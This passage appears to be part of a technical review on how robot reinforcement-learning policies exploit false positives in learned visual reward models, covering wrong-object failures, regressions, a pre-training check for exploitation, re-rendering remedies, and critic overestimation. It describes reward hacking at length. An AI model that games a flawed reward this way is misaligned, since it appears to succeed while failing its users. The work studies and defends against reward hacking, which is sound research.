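Robotics researchers encountered this problem before vision-language models were available. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a small image classifier to recognize success and used the logarithm of its output as the reward. They explain that a policy can exploit such a classifier by reaching states unlike the classifier's training images, where its output may be high even when the robot has not succeeded.

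Singh and colleagues tested two remedies on a physical arm. In one, a person periodically labelled the image with the highest success score since the last request, and the classifier trained on the answer. They found that this worked better than the usual practice of asking about the most uncertain images, because the policy learns to reach high-scoring images, so those include the harmful errors. The other remedy continually retrained the classifier, using images from the policy's own attempts as examples of failure.

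| Task | Classifier left unchanged | Human labels | Policy's images as failures | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Each figure is the success rate over 10 trials. A person answered only 25 to 75 questions per run. The policies started from scratch, so those that scored zero failed to learn rather than regressed.

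Human labels should help a competent policy for the same reason they helped these beginner policies. Labeling the policy's own images as failures is harder to justify, because if the policy already succeeds in 80% of its attempts, many images of real successes would be labeled as failures.

Yang and colleagues added an imitation term to the training objective, which penalizes actions that differ from those in human demonstrations. A KL penalty instead penalizes differences from the initial policy, even where that policy behaves badly. They report that the robot's behaviour got worse during training without the imitation term, and they say the term makes the policy less likely to exploit false positives.

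This is one of the few reports of a physical robot deteriorating under a learned reward, but Yang and colleagues give no success rates for the runs without the imitation term. They also did not repeat those runs with a correct reward, so errors in the critic or forgetting may have contributed to the decline. The critic clearly mattered in their system, because training on a simulated task succeeded with Cal-QL, which keeps the critic's predictions on a realistic scale, while three other algorithms learned little or nothing.

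### Large gains from weak starting policies

Lee et al. and Liang et al. both finetuned physical robot arms with diffusion steering (DSRL). The initial policy turns random noise into an action over several small steps. DSRL leaves this policy unchanged and trains a second, smaller one to choose the noise.

Steering limits what can go wrong because the arm can only do things that the initial policy would do for some choice of noise. Developers can also recover the original behaviour by going back to random noise. But if some noise leads to success and some to failure, a faulty reward can still make the policy worse by training the smaller policy to choose the noise that leads to failure.

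The table shows success rates over 20 trials. Lee and colleagues ran the first two tasks with RoboReward 8B, and Liang and colleagues ran the other two with the smaller RoboReward 4B.

| Task | Initial policy | Human scoring | RoboReward | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 75% | 50% | 10% | not run |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 90% | 80% | 45% | not run |
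| Move a bowl from a dish rack to the table | 20% | not run | 55% | not run | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | not run | 20% | not run | 70% |

No policy ended below its starting success rate. On the drawer task, training with Gemini's scores raised the success rate by 35 percentage points, even though Gemini sometimes scored a closed drawer as a success and an open one as a failure. The final success rate was 45 points lower than with human scoring, whereas training with RoboReward's scores came within 10 points of the human-scored result.

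These initial policies were too weak to reveal a regression. Even a fall from four successes in 20 trials to none in another 20 would be weak evidence, since all four successes would fall in the first set by chance about 5% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. They saved copies of a reward model at different stages of its training, measured each copy's error on held-out simulated attempts, and trained policies with each one. Across three tasks, accuracy and final policy performance correlated at 0.83. The physical arm also performed better with the more accurate reward model, RoboReward 8B, which had an average benchmark error of 0.67, compared with 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

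The correlation is strong, but it comes mainly from copies of one model trained for different lengths of time, so it is less informative about models that make different kinds of mistakes. GPT-5 mini had a lower average error on the benchmark than RoboReward 4B (0.69 against 0.85), but when Liang and colleagues tested both on 100 new videos, GPT-5 mini detected 20% of the failures and RoboReward 4B detected 69%. The two tests used the models in different ways, which may explain part of the reversal. Average error also counts a success scored too low the same as a failure scored too high, though only the second error lets a policy earn reward by failing.

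### How a false success affects the rest of the attempt

In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the reward model's output also determined when an attempt to move the bowl ended. The attempt stopped as soon as Robometer's success probability passed 0.6 or RoboReward gave a score of 5, or after 240 steps if neither happened.

During training on this task, RoboReward produced 6 true positives and 45 false positives, while Robometer produced 18 true positives and no false ones. Many of RoboReward's false positives occurred when the arm handled the wrong object. RoboReward had been trained on successful videos with changed instructions, which should have taught it to give low scores in this situation, but that training was evidently not enough in a cluttered scene.

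Stopping early prevents the arm from correcting its mistake and finishing the task, so the policy gets less practice at the later steps. The critic also learns from a record in which the mistake led straight to success. Because a critic estimates the value of each situation partly from the situations that follow, it then raises its estimates for the steps leading up to the mistake.

The reward in this experiment also favoured speed. Each step before success earned −1 plus the predicted progress, which lies between 0 and 1. If predicted progress averages 0.5, each step loses half a point. Ignoring discounting, a real success after 100 steps then loses about 50 points, while a false one after 60 steps loses only 30. The detector counts both attempts as successes, so the faster, false one scores higher. In the theoretical model, a false positive that outscores a real success is what eventually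 drives a policy below its starting point.

Checking for success throughout an attempt also creates more chances for error. If a detector checks a failing attempt 30 times, with an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing it each time, it will pass about 45% of such attempts. Errors on neighbouring frames are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. Lee and colleagues used RoboReward only once per attempt, at the end, which is how they had trained it. This may be one reason it worked better in their experiments.

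The policy trained with RoboReward still improved at moving the bowl, even though most of the reported successes were false. The progress scores may have provided useful guidance before the false verdicts, and steering kept the arm close to behaviour the policy had already learned. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Reward errors mattered more in the two-stage task. Once the reward model classified the corn as in the pot, the instruction changed to putting on the lid, and the penalty for each step became smaller. RoboReward often gave a score of 5 when the corn had landed near the pot instead of in it. The arm then practised the second stage with the corn still outside, and could complete it by covering an empty pot.

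Success on the whole task was 20% both before and after training. Liang and colleagues report that the trained policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack. The initial policy already tended to miss the pot, and training reinforced this by rewarding false successes.

Although Robometer passed no failures on the bowl, it missed 23% of failures on average in the test on 100 new videos. It also works only from images, so it cannot detect a weak grip until the object slips.

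RoboFuME has a similar weakness. It runs with little supervision by alternating between the task and a second task that undoes it. If the robot wrongly detects success, it tries to put back an object it never moved.

### Finetuning from stronger policies

Some physical robots have started from much higher success rates. Yang and colleagues trained their initial policies on recorded demonstrations, then finetuned them for two to four hours with the yes-or-no reward and the imitation term. On three tasks, they checked the reward's outputs against a hand-written success test.

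| Task | Initial policy | After finetuning | Failures that passed | Reported successes that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a cloth | 70% | 85% | 1.2% | 92.0% |
| Cover a block with a cloth | 60% | 80% | 6.3% | 15.3% |
| Move a pot to a drying rack | 35% | 55% | 6.1% | 24.3% |
| Put a lid on a pot | 40% | 95% | not reported | not reported |
| Sweep candies across a tray | 47% | 66% | not reported | not reported |

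The candy scores are the average share of candies swept into place, and the others are success rates over 20 trials. Every score rose, including those of the two policies that began at 60% and 70%.

The reward passed only a small share of failures, but this is weak evidence for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the policies exploited it very little, because real successes were rare in the data. In the cloth-covering task, the published error rates imply that only about 6% of the states the robot visited were successes, so even a small false-positive rate produced more than five false successes for every real one. The reward's 89.4% accuracy is not reassuring either, because a model that always answered "no" would have been right about 94% of the time.

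The policy still got better at covering the block, which fits the theory. The reward passed about 19% of real successes and 6% of failures, so Youden's index was about 0.13, and training should have favoured success unless the policy found a kind of failure that passed more often than successes did. The imitation term made that less likely, and the same reward might have been much less safe without it.

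*ConRFT* (Chen, Tian et al., 2025) finetuned vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output the robot's movements. For each of eight tasks, it trained a classifier on examples of success and failure and used the classifier's output as the reward. Every policy improved, from succeeding in 20–55% of trials to 80–100%. Two larger models, tested on three of the tasks, started at 30–65% and both reached 100% on all three.

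Chen and colleagues guided these policies with both the classifier and an imitation term, which they kept throughout. A person also took control when the robot got stuck or was about to cause damage, and these corrections became new demonstrations for the policy to imitate. The researchers warn that a robot could learn to hold its gripper in a position that produces a false positive from the classifier, but they did not measure how often such false positives occurred.

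Two of the comparison methods did end below their starting points. Success at hanging a decorative knot fell from 55% to 50% with a method that imitates human corrections and uses no reward. Success at inserting a wheel fell from 35% to 30% with a method that uses a critic to choose better actions for the policy to imitate. Each fall was one trial in 20, which could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues attribute the first poor result to inconsistent corrections and the second to a critic trained on too narrow a range of situations. They do not attribute either to the classifier.

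## Simulated robot experiments that record the true outcome

A simulator tracks every object's position, so a program can check whether each attempt succeeded without using the images that the learned reward relies on. Researchers can also use the result of this check as the reward in a control run and compare that run with the one trained on the learned reward.

Luo and colleagues designed CriticHack to make this comparison. They finetuned policies for simulated robot arms against learned visual rewards on two tasks, and used the simulator to count how often the arm succeeded, acted on the wrong object, or failed in some other way.

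### More successes and more wrong drawers

In the first task, the arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the arm doesn't open the middle drawer far enough and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure.

The initial policy had learned only from demonstrations. Each run finetuned it with PPO on 5,040 attempts. The reward was usually Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, but in the control runs it was how far the middle drawer had opened, up to 54 mm. Luo and colleagues tested all the finished policies on the same 512 simulated attempts.

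| Reward used in training | Runs | Success (17.2% initially) | Wrong-object failures (14.1% initially) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | 3 | 22.9% | 25.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Correct reward | 5 | 31.1% | 15.7% |

All three ways of using a learned reward raised both success and wrong-object failures, while the correct reward raised success with almost no increase in wrong-object failures. Three more runs with Robometer's score and three more with the correct reward gave similar results. Across all eight runs, policies trained on Robometer had a wrong-object failure rate 8.3 points higher and a success rate 4.5 points lower than those trained on the correct reward.

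The gain in success overstates the improvement, because about half of it came from attempts in which the arm opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one further out. Attempts that opened only the middle drawer became 4.8 points more common with Robometer, compared with 10.8 points with the correct reward.

The published recipe, which penalizes the policy for each step until Robometer detects success, had the same problem. In a related set of drawer attempts, its detector classified 89% of wrong-object failures as successes, but only 73% of actual successes. It also tended to detect success sooner in the wrong-object failures, so the policy received smaller penalties for them.

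Policies finetuned with Robometer and policies finetuned with the correct reward ended at nearly the same KL divergence from the initial policy, about 2.5 and 2.3 nats per decision respectively. A KL limit would therefore not have separated the bad policies from the good ones.

The pattern held on a second drawer layout, with an initial policy that had already had some training against learned rewards. Training against Robometer raised success from 23.0% to 31.4% and wrong-object failures from 16.6% to 20.4%. Both increases came mainly from attempts that had previously failed in some other way. When the same test attempts were compared before and after training, across five runs, 302 of these other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

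Luo and colleagues then ran policies from the first layout on a physical Franka Research 3 arm, without further training. They chose the main comparison before the first trial and ran 120 trials each for the initial policy and the policy finetuned with each reward. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the correct reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with Robometer but only to 10.0% with the correct reward. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

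### Why overall accuracy hid the problem

Robometer looked accurate on the initial policy's attempts, with an AUROC of 0.850. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so a perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

That figure is an average over two very different kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts that mostly made little progress, and successes outscored these 91.4% of the time. The other 72 were wrong-object failures, and successes outscored them only 53.9% of the time. Weighting each figure by its share of the failures gives

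$$\frac{352}{424}\times0.914+\frac{72}{424}\times0.539\approx0.850$$

The model could therefore rank wrong-object failures against successes almost at random and still have a high overall AUROC. On the second layout, it ranked these failures above successes more than half the time, but its overall AUROC across the initial and trained policies was 0.813.

Robometer's scores reflected whether the arm was opening a drawer but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the top drawer, scores for attempts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75, while scores for wrong-object failures, which were now correct, barely changed (from 0.62 to 0.60). With the instruction "pick up the cup", all the scores fell nearly to zero.

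Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This seems to conflict with the drawer experiments, but their result concerns success, which did rise in those experiments. Overall accuracy mostly reflects how well a reward model recognizes the most common failures, which is what a weak policy needs to improve. It is much less informative about how well the model recognizes a rarer failure that resembles success, and a competent policy may have few other failures left.

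### Predicting the failure before training

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common when its average score exceeds that of the behaviour it can replace. Luo and colleagues turned this rule into a check that needs only the initial policy:

1. Run the initial policy, between 120 and 512 times in their studies.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
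3. Score every attempt with the learned reward.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace.

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt. These failures scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so the check predicted that they would become more common, even though successes scored slightly higher, at 0.64. The check gave the same prediction on videos of the physical arm, where wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and all attempts averaged 0.10.

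The second task was a harder test because Luo and colleagues made their predictions before training. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. In half of the 48 demonstrations the initial policy learned from, the arm stacked the decoy. The policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack replaced a correct one, and the check had to compare those two outcomes.

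Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from one of the two positions. When a near-red decoy was in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the check predicted more wrong stacks. It predicted no increase when the cubes swapped places. It also predicted no increase when the decoy stayed in the higher-scoring position but was blue in half of the training attempts, because Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube.

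All three predictions were right. In the flagged placement, training on Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on the correct reward eliminated them. In the other two placements, training on Robometer reduced wrong stacks from 18% to zero and raised success from roughly 18% to 88% in one and 84% in the other. The same reward model therefore made the policy worse or better depending only on where the two cubes lay.

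The check flagged five of the nine studies and cleared the other four, and the training results matched all nine predictions. Luo and colleagues made seven of these predictions before training. The studies cover only two tasks and three initial policies, so they are not independent.

The check also depends on knowing which outcomes to compare. If Luo and colleagues had compared wrong stacks with all attempts, the comparison they used for the drawer, they would have flagged the swapped placement too, even though training removed the wrong stacks there. Wrong stacks scored 0.52 in that task, against an overall average of 0.34. The check also requires naming the dangerous kind of failure in advance, and the initial policy's attempts will not include an exploit that first appears during training.

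### Runs in which success itself fell

None of the drawer policies described so far regressed, if success is the true reward. Regressions occurred in a second set of experiments, reported mainly in the appendices. In these experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the policy that generates the arm's movements and trained only a small selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to turn into movement. The selector initially chose at random.

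The table covers the two combinations of task and learned reward in which wrong-object failures rose in every run. LIV is an older model that scores how closely the final image matches the instruction. The stacking results are for the blue decoy.

| Task, learned reward and algorithm | Initial successes | After training on learned reward | After training on correct reward | Wrong-object failures, initially and after learned reward |
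|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer, PPO | 4 of 32 | 3 | 24 | 9, 24 |
| Drawer, Robometer, PPO | 11 of 32 | 2 | 19 | 4, 28 |
| Drawer, Robometer, PPO | 6 of 32 | 2 | 18 | 6, 28 |
| Drawer, Robometer, GRPO | 12 of 64 | 4 | 54 | 8, 54 |
| Drawer, Robometer, GRPO | 10 of 64 | 4 | 58 | 14, 53 |
| Stacking, LIV, PPO | 20 of 64 | 6 | 63 | 21, 46 |
| Stacking, LIV, PPO | 24 of 64 | 3 | 57 | 18, 42 |
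| Stacking, LIV, GRPO | 15 of 64 | 2 | 55 | 18, 53 |
| Stacking, LIV, GRPO | 22 of 64 | 5 | 51 | 15, 36 |

Success fell in all nine runs. In the two GRPO runs on the drawer, it fell from 19% to 6% and from 16% to 6%. The declines are statistically clear in all but the first PPO run and the second GRPO run on the drawer.

The drawer runs isolate the effect of the learned reward unusually well. Critic error cannot explain the regression, because the selector had no critic. Even PPO compared each score with the average of its batch instead. Forgetting is also an implausible cause, because the movement policy was frozen and every attempt started from the same scene. Good behaviour was achievable, since with the correct reward the GRPO selectors succeeded in 84% and 91% of attempts.

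Success fell here because the selector could concentrate on the few highest-scoring sequences. When Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 attempts from the second drawer layout by Robometer's score, 13 of the top 16 were failures involving the wrong object. LIV was even less suitable for stacking because its score fell when policies learned the task from the correct reward.

The reweighting formula described these changes well. Its predictions were based on attempts from other selectors and matched to the observed gain in learned reward. Across 26 settings, their rank correlation with the measured changes was 0.79 for success and 0.89 for wrong-object failures.

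Luo and colleagues selected the nine runs for their wrong-object failures, so these runs do not show how common regression is. The full set has 29 settings from 20 runs, with each stacking run tested on two decoy colours. Success clearly fell in eight settings and rose in eight others, judging by the 95% intervals.

### Scoring a corrected scene

If a policy earns reward by moving the wrong object, one remedy is to hide that movement from the reward model. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues restored the simulator to its state at each video frame, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and re-rendered the frame. Robometer then scored the new frames with the original instruction. This method doesn't require labels or retraining the reward model.

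On the drawer task, the re-rendered reward raised success from 17.2% to 31.3%, while wrong-object failures rose only from 14.1% to 16.0%. These results were about the same as with the correct reward. In the stacking placement where Robometer had done the most damage, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the physical arm, the drawer policies had 18.3% success and 10.8% wrong-object failures.

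A control experiment confirmed that the improvement came from resetting the objects. Luo and colleagues rendered the frames again without moving anything, so Robometer received images of the scene as the arm had left it. Three stacking runs started from a policy with 24 successes in 128 attempts. Two ended with 1 success each and the third with 29, while wrong stacks rose from 26 to between 47 and 91. The two severe regressions, from 19% to under 1%, show that success can also collapse when training can change the whole movement policy.

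Luo and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, which caused a regression of its own. They gave a drawer attempt no reward if any object not named in the instruction had moved more than 1 mm. But the arm had nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, so the rule turned nearly all of them into false negatives. Success fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts, or from 17% to 5%. Wrong-object failures also fell, from 72 to 29, which suggests that the arm learned to leave the drawers alone. This was a single run, and its result differs from the arithmetic experiments with language models, where systematic false negatives only delayed learning. Those models found another way to write a correct answer, whereas the arm may have had no easy way to open one drawer without touching the others.

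Re-rendering requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can help a physical robot only if the policy trains in simulation. It also cannot correct mistakes about the named object, such as counting an attempt as successful while the gripper is still holding the cube above the block.

Where labels are available, a small success classifier can serve the same purpose. For the second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled attempts and used its output as the reward. Success rose 15.8 percentage points from 23.0%, and wrong-object failures did not increase.

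### What a competent policy might do differently

The CriticHack policies that received full finetuning began at 17–23% success, so finetuning had many low-scoring failures to remove. Each result also comes from only one to eight runs, and the experiments cover only two tasks.

For a competent policy, the average score is close to the average score of a success. Suppose a drawer policy succeeds in 90% of attempts and splits its failures evenly between wrong-object and other failures. If each outcome kept its average score from the first layout, the overall average would be about 0.62. Wrong-object failures score 0.61, just below that average, so the check would no longer flag them. On the second layout, wrong-object failures scored 0.70 and successes 0.63, so the check would flag them however competent the policy was. A competent policy also has few other failures left, so any large increase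 in wrong-object failures would have to replace successes. As the policy improves, it therefore matters more whether the learned reward ranks successes above the failures that most resemble them. Nobody has yet tested this by repeating the experiment with a policy that already succeeds most of the time.

### Policies that learned from scratch

Simulated experiments have also shown how visual rewards mislead policies that start with no skill. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play three games by following written instructions. A vision-language model converted the instruction and the recent images into lists of numbers, and the agent earned extra reward when the two lists were similar. Other agents earned a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. The scores summarize how reliably each agent completed the steps of the game. Higher scores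 are better, but the scales differ between games.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, latest image only | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, several images | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Similarity, several images, plus exploration bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

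The agents did worse with the vision-language reward than with the exploration bonus alone, and in Minigrid and Crafter they did worse than with no added reward. These are not regressions, because every agent began from scratch, but they show that adding a flawed reward can make an agent perform worse than it would have without it.

Held-out accuracy again predicted agent performance poorly. One Crafter reward model had 98% precision on test data, meaning that nearly all the examples it accepted were correct, but the agent scored 10.8 with it and 16.8 without it. The reward model may not be the only cause, because Huang and colleagues found that the fixed list of instructions itself hindered agents in Crafter, where they had to respond to attacks and other events.

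A separate experiment in Montezuma's Revenge used the game's internal state to add known errors to an otherwise perfect instruction reward. All the agents also received an exploration bonus. They reached the goal in every run with the bonus alone or with the perfect reward. Success fell to 73.3% when agents also earned small rewards for coming near each target, and to 16.7% when they could collect rewards for later instructions before completing earlier ones. Many of the agents in that last condition headed for the exit without first fetching the key.

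Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They treat the agent with only the exploration bonus as an extreme case of false negatives, since it never earned reward for following instructions. But that agent still had two sound sources of reward. In the CriticHack run that withheld reward from nearly every success, the policy had no other source of reward, and its success rate fell sharply. The harm from false negatives therefore depends on what else the policy can earn reward for.

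*From Demonstrations to Rewards* used a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to judge success after every step of its nut-assembly run. The predicted reward rose during that run, but the policy never truly succeeded.

The model's errors on demonstrations help explain the failure. Three successful demonstrations were cut into clips, some ending before the nut was in place and others after. The model passed 5.3% of the unfinished clips and 0.6% of the finished ones. Youden's index was therefore about −0.05, so the reward was slightly worse than chance even before the policy began to exploit it.

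This run started partly from a trained policy but did not measure regression. The training method, Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning, keeps a policy trained on demonstrations alongside a new one that starts untrained, and uses whichever proposed action has the higher critic value. Detecting a regression would require comparing the result with the imitation policy acting alone, but the published curves compare only predicted and true reward.

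The proposed remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the reward model. A second vision-language model suggests new wordings, and the method keeps those that reduce errors on the demonstration clips, weighting false positives far more heavily than false negatives. With the best wording for the nut task, the reward model passed no unfinished clips and 14.9% of finished ones. These clips come from successful demonstrations, so they don't include the mistakes a policy might discover during training.

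The new wordings nevertheless raised final success rates on four simulated tasks by up to 40 percentage points compared with the original instructions. On a physical arm that learned to put a lid on a pot, a policy trained with the new wording did about as well as one trained with a correct reward.

In the simulated tasks, policies trained with the correct reward peaked at 60–80% success and then declined slightly. Errors in the reward cannot explain that decline. The paper attributes it to instability in the learning algorithm, which relies on a critic and receives a reward only at the end of each attempt.

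## Experiments with a correct reward and a faulty critic

Several research groups have taken a correct reward directly from a simulator, a game or an answer key and still seen policies fall below their starting performance. False positives in the reward cannot explain those drops, so the experiments serve as a control. If the same algorithm damages a policy under a correct reward, a drop under a learned reward is weak evidence that the reward is at fault.

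The critic is usually suspected of causing the regression. Most of these experiments use a Q-function, a critic that estimates the value of taking an action in a given state, meaning the total future reward with later rewards discounted. A Q-function can rank actions the policy has hardly tried, so its mistakes can directly change what the policy does.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

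Q-learning, from which many of these algorithms descend, moves its estimate for an action towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

Suppose ten actions in the next state have the same true value, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Each error has a 93.3% chance of being below 0.15, so the chance that all ten are is $0.933^{10}$, or about 50%. The highest estimate is therefore more than 0.15 too high about half the time. It is too high by about 0.15 on average, because taking the maximum selects for positive errors even though each estimate is unbiased.

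Murphy calls this the optimizer's curse and gives an example in which it changes the decision. One action ends the episode with a reward of 0. The other leads to a state with many further actions, whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. The second action is worse, but the algorithm may choose it because one of the many actions that follow will probably look good by luck.

The errors don't have to be independent for the highest estimate to be too high. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove that this happens even if the errors on $m$ equally good actions sum to zero. If the mean squared error is $C$, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, which is 0.033 for ten actions with errors of the size above. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports that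 the bias grows with the noise and is worst when the actions have similar values. When one action is clearly best, it usually still has the highest estimate despite the noise.

The error then spreads because the critic bootstraps, meaning that its target for one state includes its own estimate for the next. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows that a critic trained this way estimates future reward plus a discounted sum of the errors remaining at every later step. If each step added a fresh bias of 0.15 and $\gamma$ were 0.99, the estimate 20 steps before the end would be about 2.7 too high, in a task where the maximum return might be 1.

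Overestimation does harm because, in practice, the errors differ between states and actions. An equal overestimate everywhere would leave the ranking of actions unchanged. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that overestimation arises when a separate policy is adjusted in small steps to raise the critic's estimates, instead of taking an explicit maximum. An overrated action becomes more common in the policy, and the critic then uses that policy to compute its next targets.

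Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, on Atari games with the game's own points as the reward, clipped to between −1 and 1. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its value estimates began to rise sharply. Their alternative, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the next action and an older copy to value it. It trained much more stably, and its best policy scored 15,150 in Asterix, compared with 6,012 for DQN's best. Both agents started from scratch, so DQN fell from a peak it had reached during training, not from a competent starting policy. DQN overestimated values in all 49 games tested but still played Pong optimally, so overestimation does not always hurt performance.

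*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial cure for overestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues found it ineffective in actor-critic methods, where the policy changes so slowly that its two networks stay nearly identical. They instead train two critics and use the lower estimate. This can make values too low, but they consider that far safer than overestimation because the policy avoids actions that look bad, so the error doesn't spread through policy updates. That argument suits a policy that is still looking for good actions, but a competent policy already relies on some, and a critic that undervalues them can drive the policy away from them.

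### When the critic undervalues a good action

Suppose a robot's usual action is worth 0.9, but the critic values it at 0.2. While exploring, the robot tries a mediocre action worth 0.5, and the critic learns that value. The mediocre action now looks better than the usual one, so the next updates make the mediocre action more common. Performance falls from 0.9 towards 0.5 even though every reward was correct.

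If the critic had undervalued both actions by 0.7, the robot would have kept its habit. The harm comes from correcting one estimate before the other. Performance can recover if the policy still takes the good action often enough for the critic to correct that estimate too.

Critics acquire such low values from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy and a critic on a fixed set of recordings. The critic cannot test its guesses about actions missing from the recordings, and the optimizer's curse would make the policy choose the most overrated ones. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) therefore adds a penalty to the critic's training loss:

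$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

The first term pushes down the value of actions the policy would choose, and the second pushes up the value of recorded actions. The penalty does not specify when the values are low enough.

*Cal-QL* followed a CQL policy through a simulated pick-and-place task with a correct pass/fail reward. After offline training, the policy succeeded about half the time. When online finetuning began, the policy's success rate dropped and the critic's average value jumped. Success recovered while the values rose to a realistic scale.

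The proposed remedy, calibration, sets a floor. Let $V^\mu(s)$ be the average return that the recorded behaviour earned from state $s$. Calibrated Q-learning replaces $Q(s,a)$ in the first term of the penalty with

$$\max\left(Q(s,a),\,V^\mu(s)\right)$$

Once an estimate falls below $V^\mu(s)$, lowering it further no longer reduces the loss. If the recorded attempts earned 0.6 on average, the robot's usual action would keep a value of about 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the action worth 0.5 would no longer displace it. An action worth 0.7 could still displace it, so the protection depends on how well the recorded attempts did.

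The table shows scores out of 100 before and after finetuning. In the middle column, pretraining uses CQL and finetuning uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm without the conservative penalty.

| Task | CQL throughout | CQL, then SAC | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a pen with a robot hand | 55 → 13 | 48 → 10 | 79 → 99 |
| Kitchen, some complete demonstrations | 71 → 75 | 71 → 0 | 67 → 79 |
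| Kitchen, only incomplete demonstrations | 56 → 50 | 59 → 1 | 38 → 80 |
| Large maze, varied recordings | 25 → 87 | 36 → 0 | 33 → 95 |
| Pick and place with a distractor | 50 → 97 | 42 → 41 | 49 → 99 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 42 → 71 | 42 → 29 | 44 → 90 |

Some of these regressions are as severe as any that learned rewards have caused, even though the reward was correct. Switching to SAC left the policy worse than it started in 8 of the 11 tasks. CQL did so in two, and the calibrated method in none. The final scores also don't show temporary drops in performance. CQL nearly doubled its success at pick and place by the end, but a developer who had stopped early in finetuning would have kept a policy worse than the original.

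The risk of collapse depends on how varied the recordings are. In one maze, where the recordings came from a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal, CQL's policy collapsed during finetuning and never recovered. With varied recordings of the same maze, CQL and the calibrated method performed similarly. Demonstrations of a robot task tend to be narrow in the same way, since a skilled operator repeats one good solution.

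Policies that start out more competent also seem more likely to get worse. An appendix to *Cal-QL* covers 15 simulated running and hopping tasks, scored so that 1 is about expert level. CQL's policies got worse in only two tasks, falling from 1.00 to 0.73 and from 1.00 to 0.56. The calibrated method got worse in one, falling from 0.96, its highest starting score, to 0.77. Scores near the ceiling have more room to fall than to rise, so chance alone would produce some of this pattern.

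### What happens without the old recordings

The calibrated method keeps training on the old recordings during finetuning. When Zhou and colleagues removed them, success in the simulated kitchen fell to nearly zero for two of their three algorithms. The calibrated critic prevented a permanent collapse, but the policy trained with it struggled to improve on its starting score.

They trace the drop to a "downward spiral" in the critic. Suppose finetuning takes the robot to a state that is missing from the recordings. The state's true value is 0.9, but the conservative critic estimates it at 0.1. Bootstrapping then pulls the critic's estimate for the familiar state before it towards 0.1. If the recordings were still in the training data, other examples would keep the familiar state's estimate high.

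Zhou and colleagues kept 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% recorded data in each batch. The less they kept, the more the critic's error grew on the recorded states, while its error on newly visited states stayed small in every case. A developer who monitored only the current training loss would see a critic that fits its data well and miss the problem.

Their method, Warm-start RL (WSRL), first runs the unchanged initial policy for 5,000 steps and adds this experience to the training data. It then trains with SAC, the algorithm that did badly in the table above, but with ten critics instead of the usual two and more critic updates per step. WSRL outperformed the earlier methods that discard the recordings and matched or beat those that keep them.

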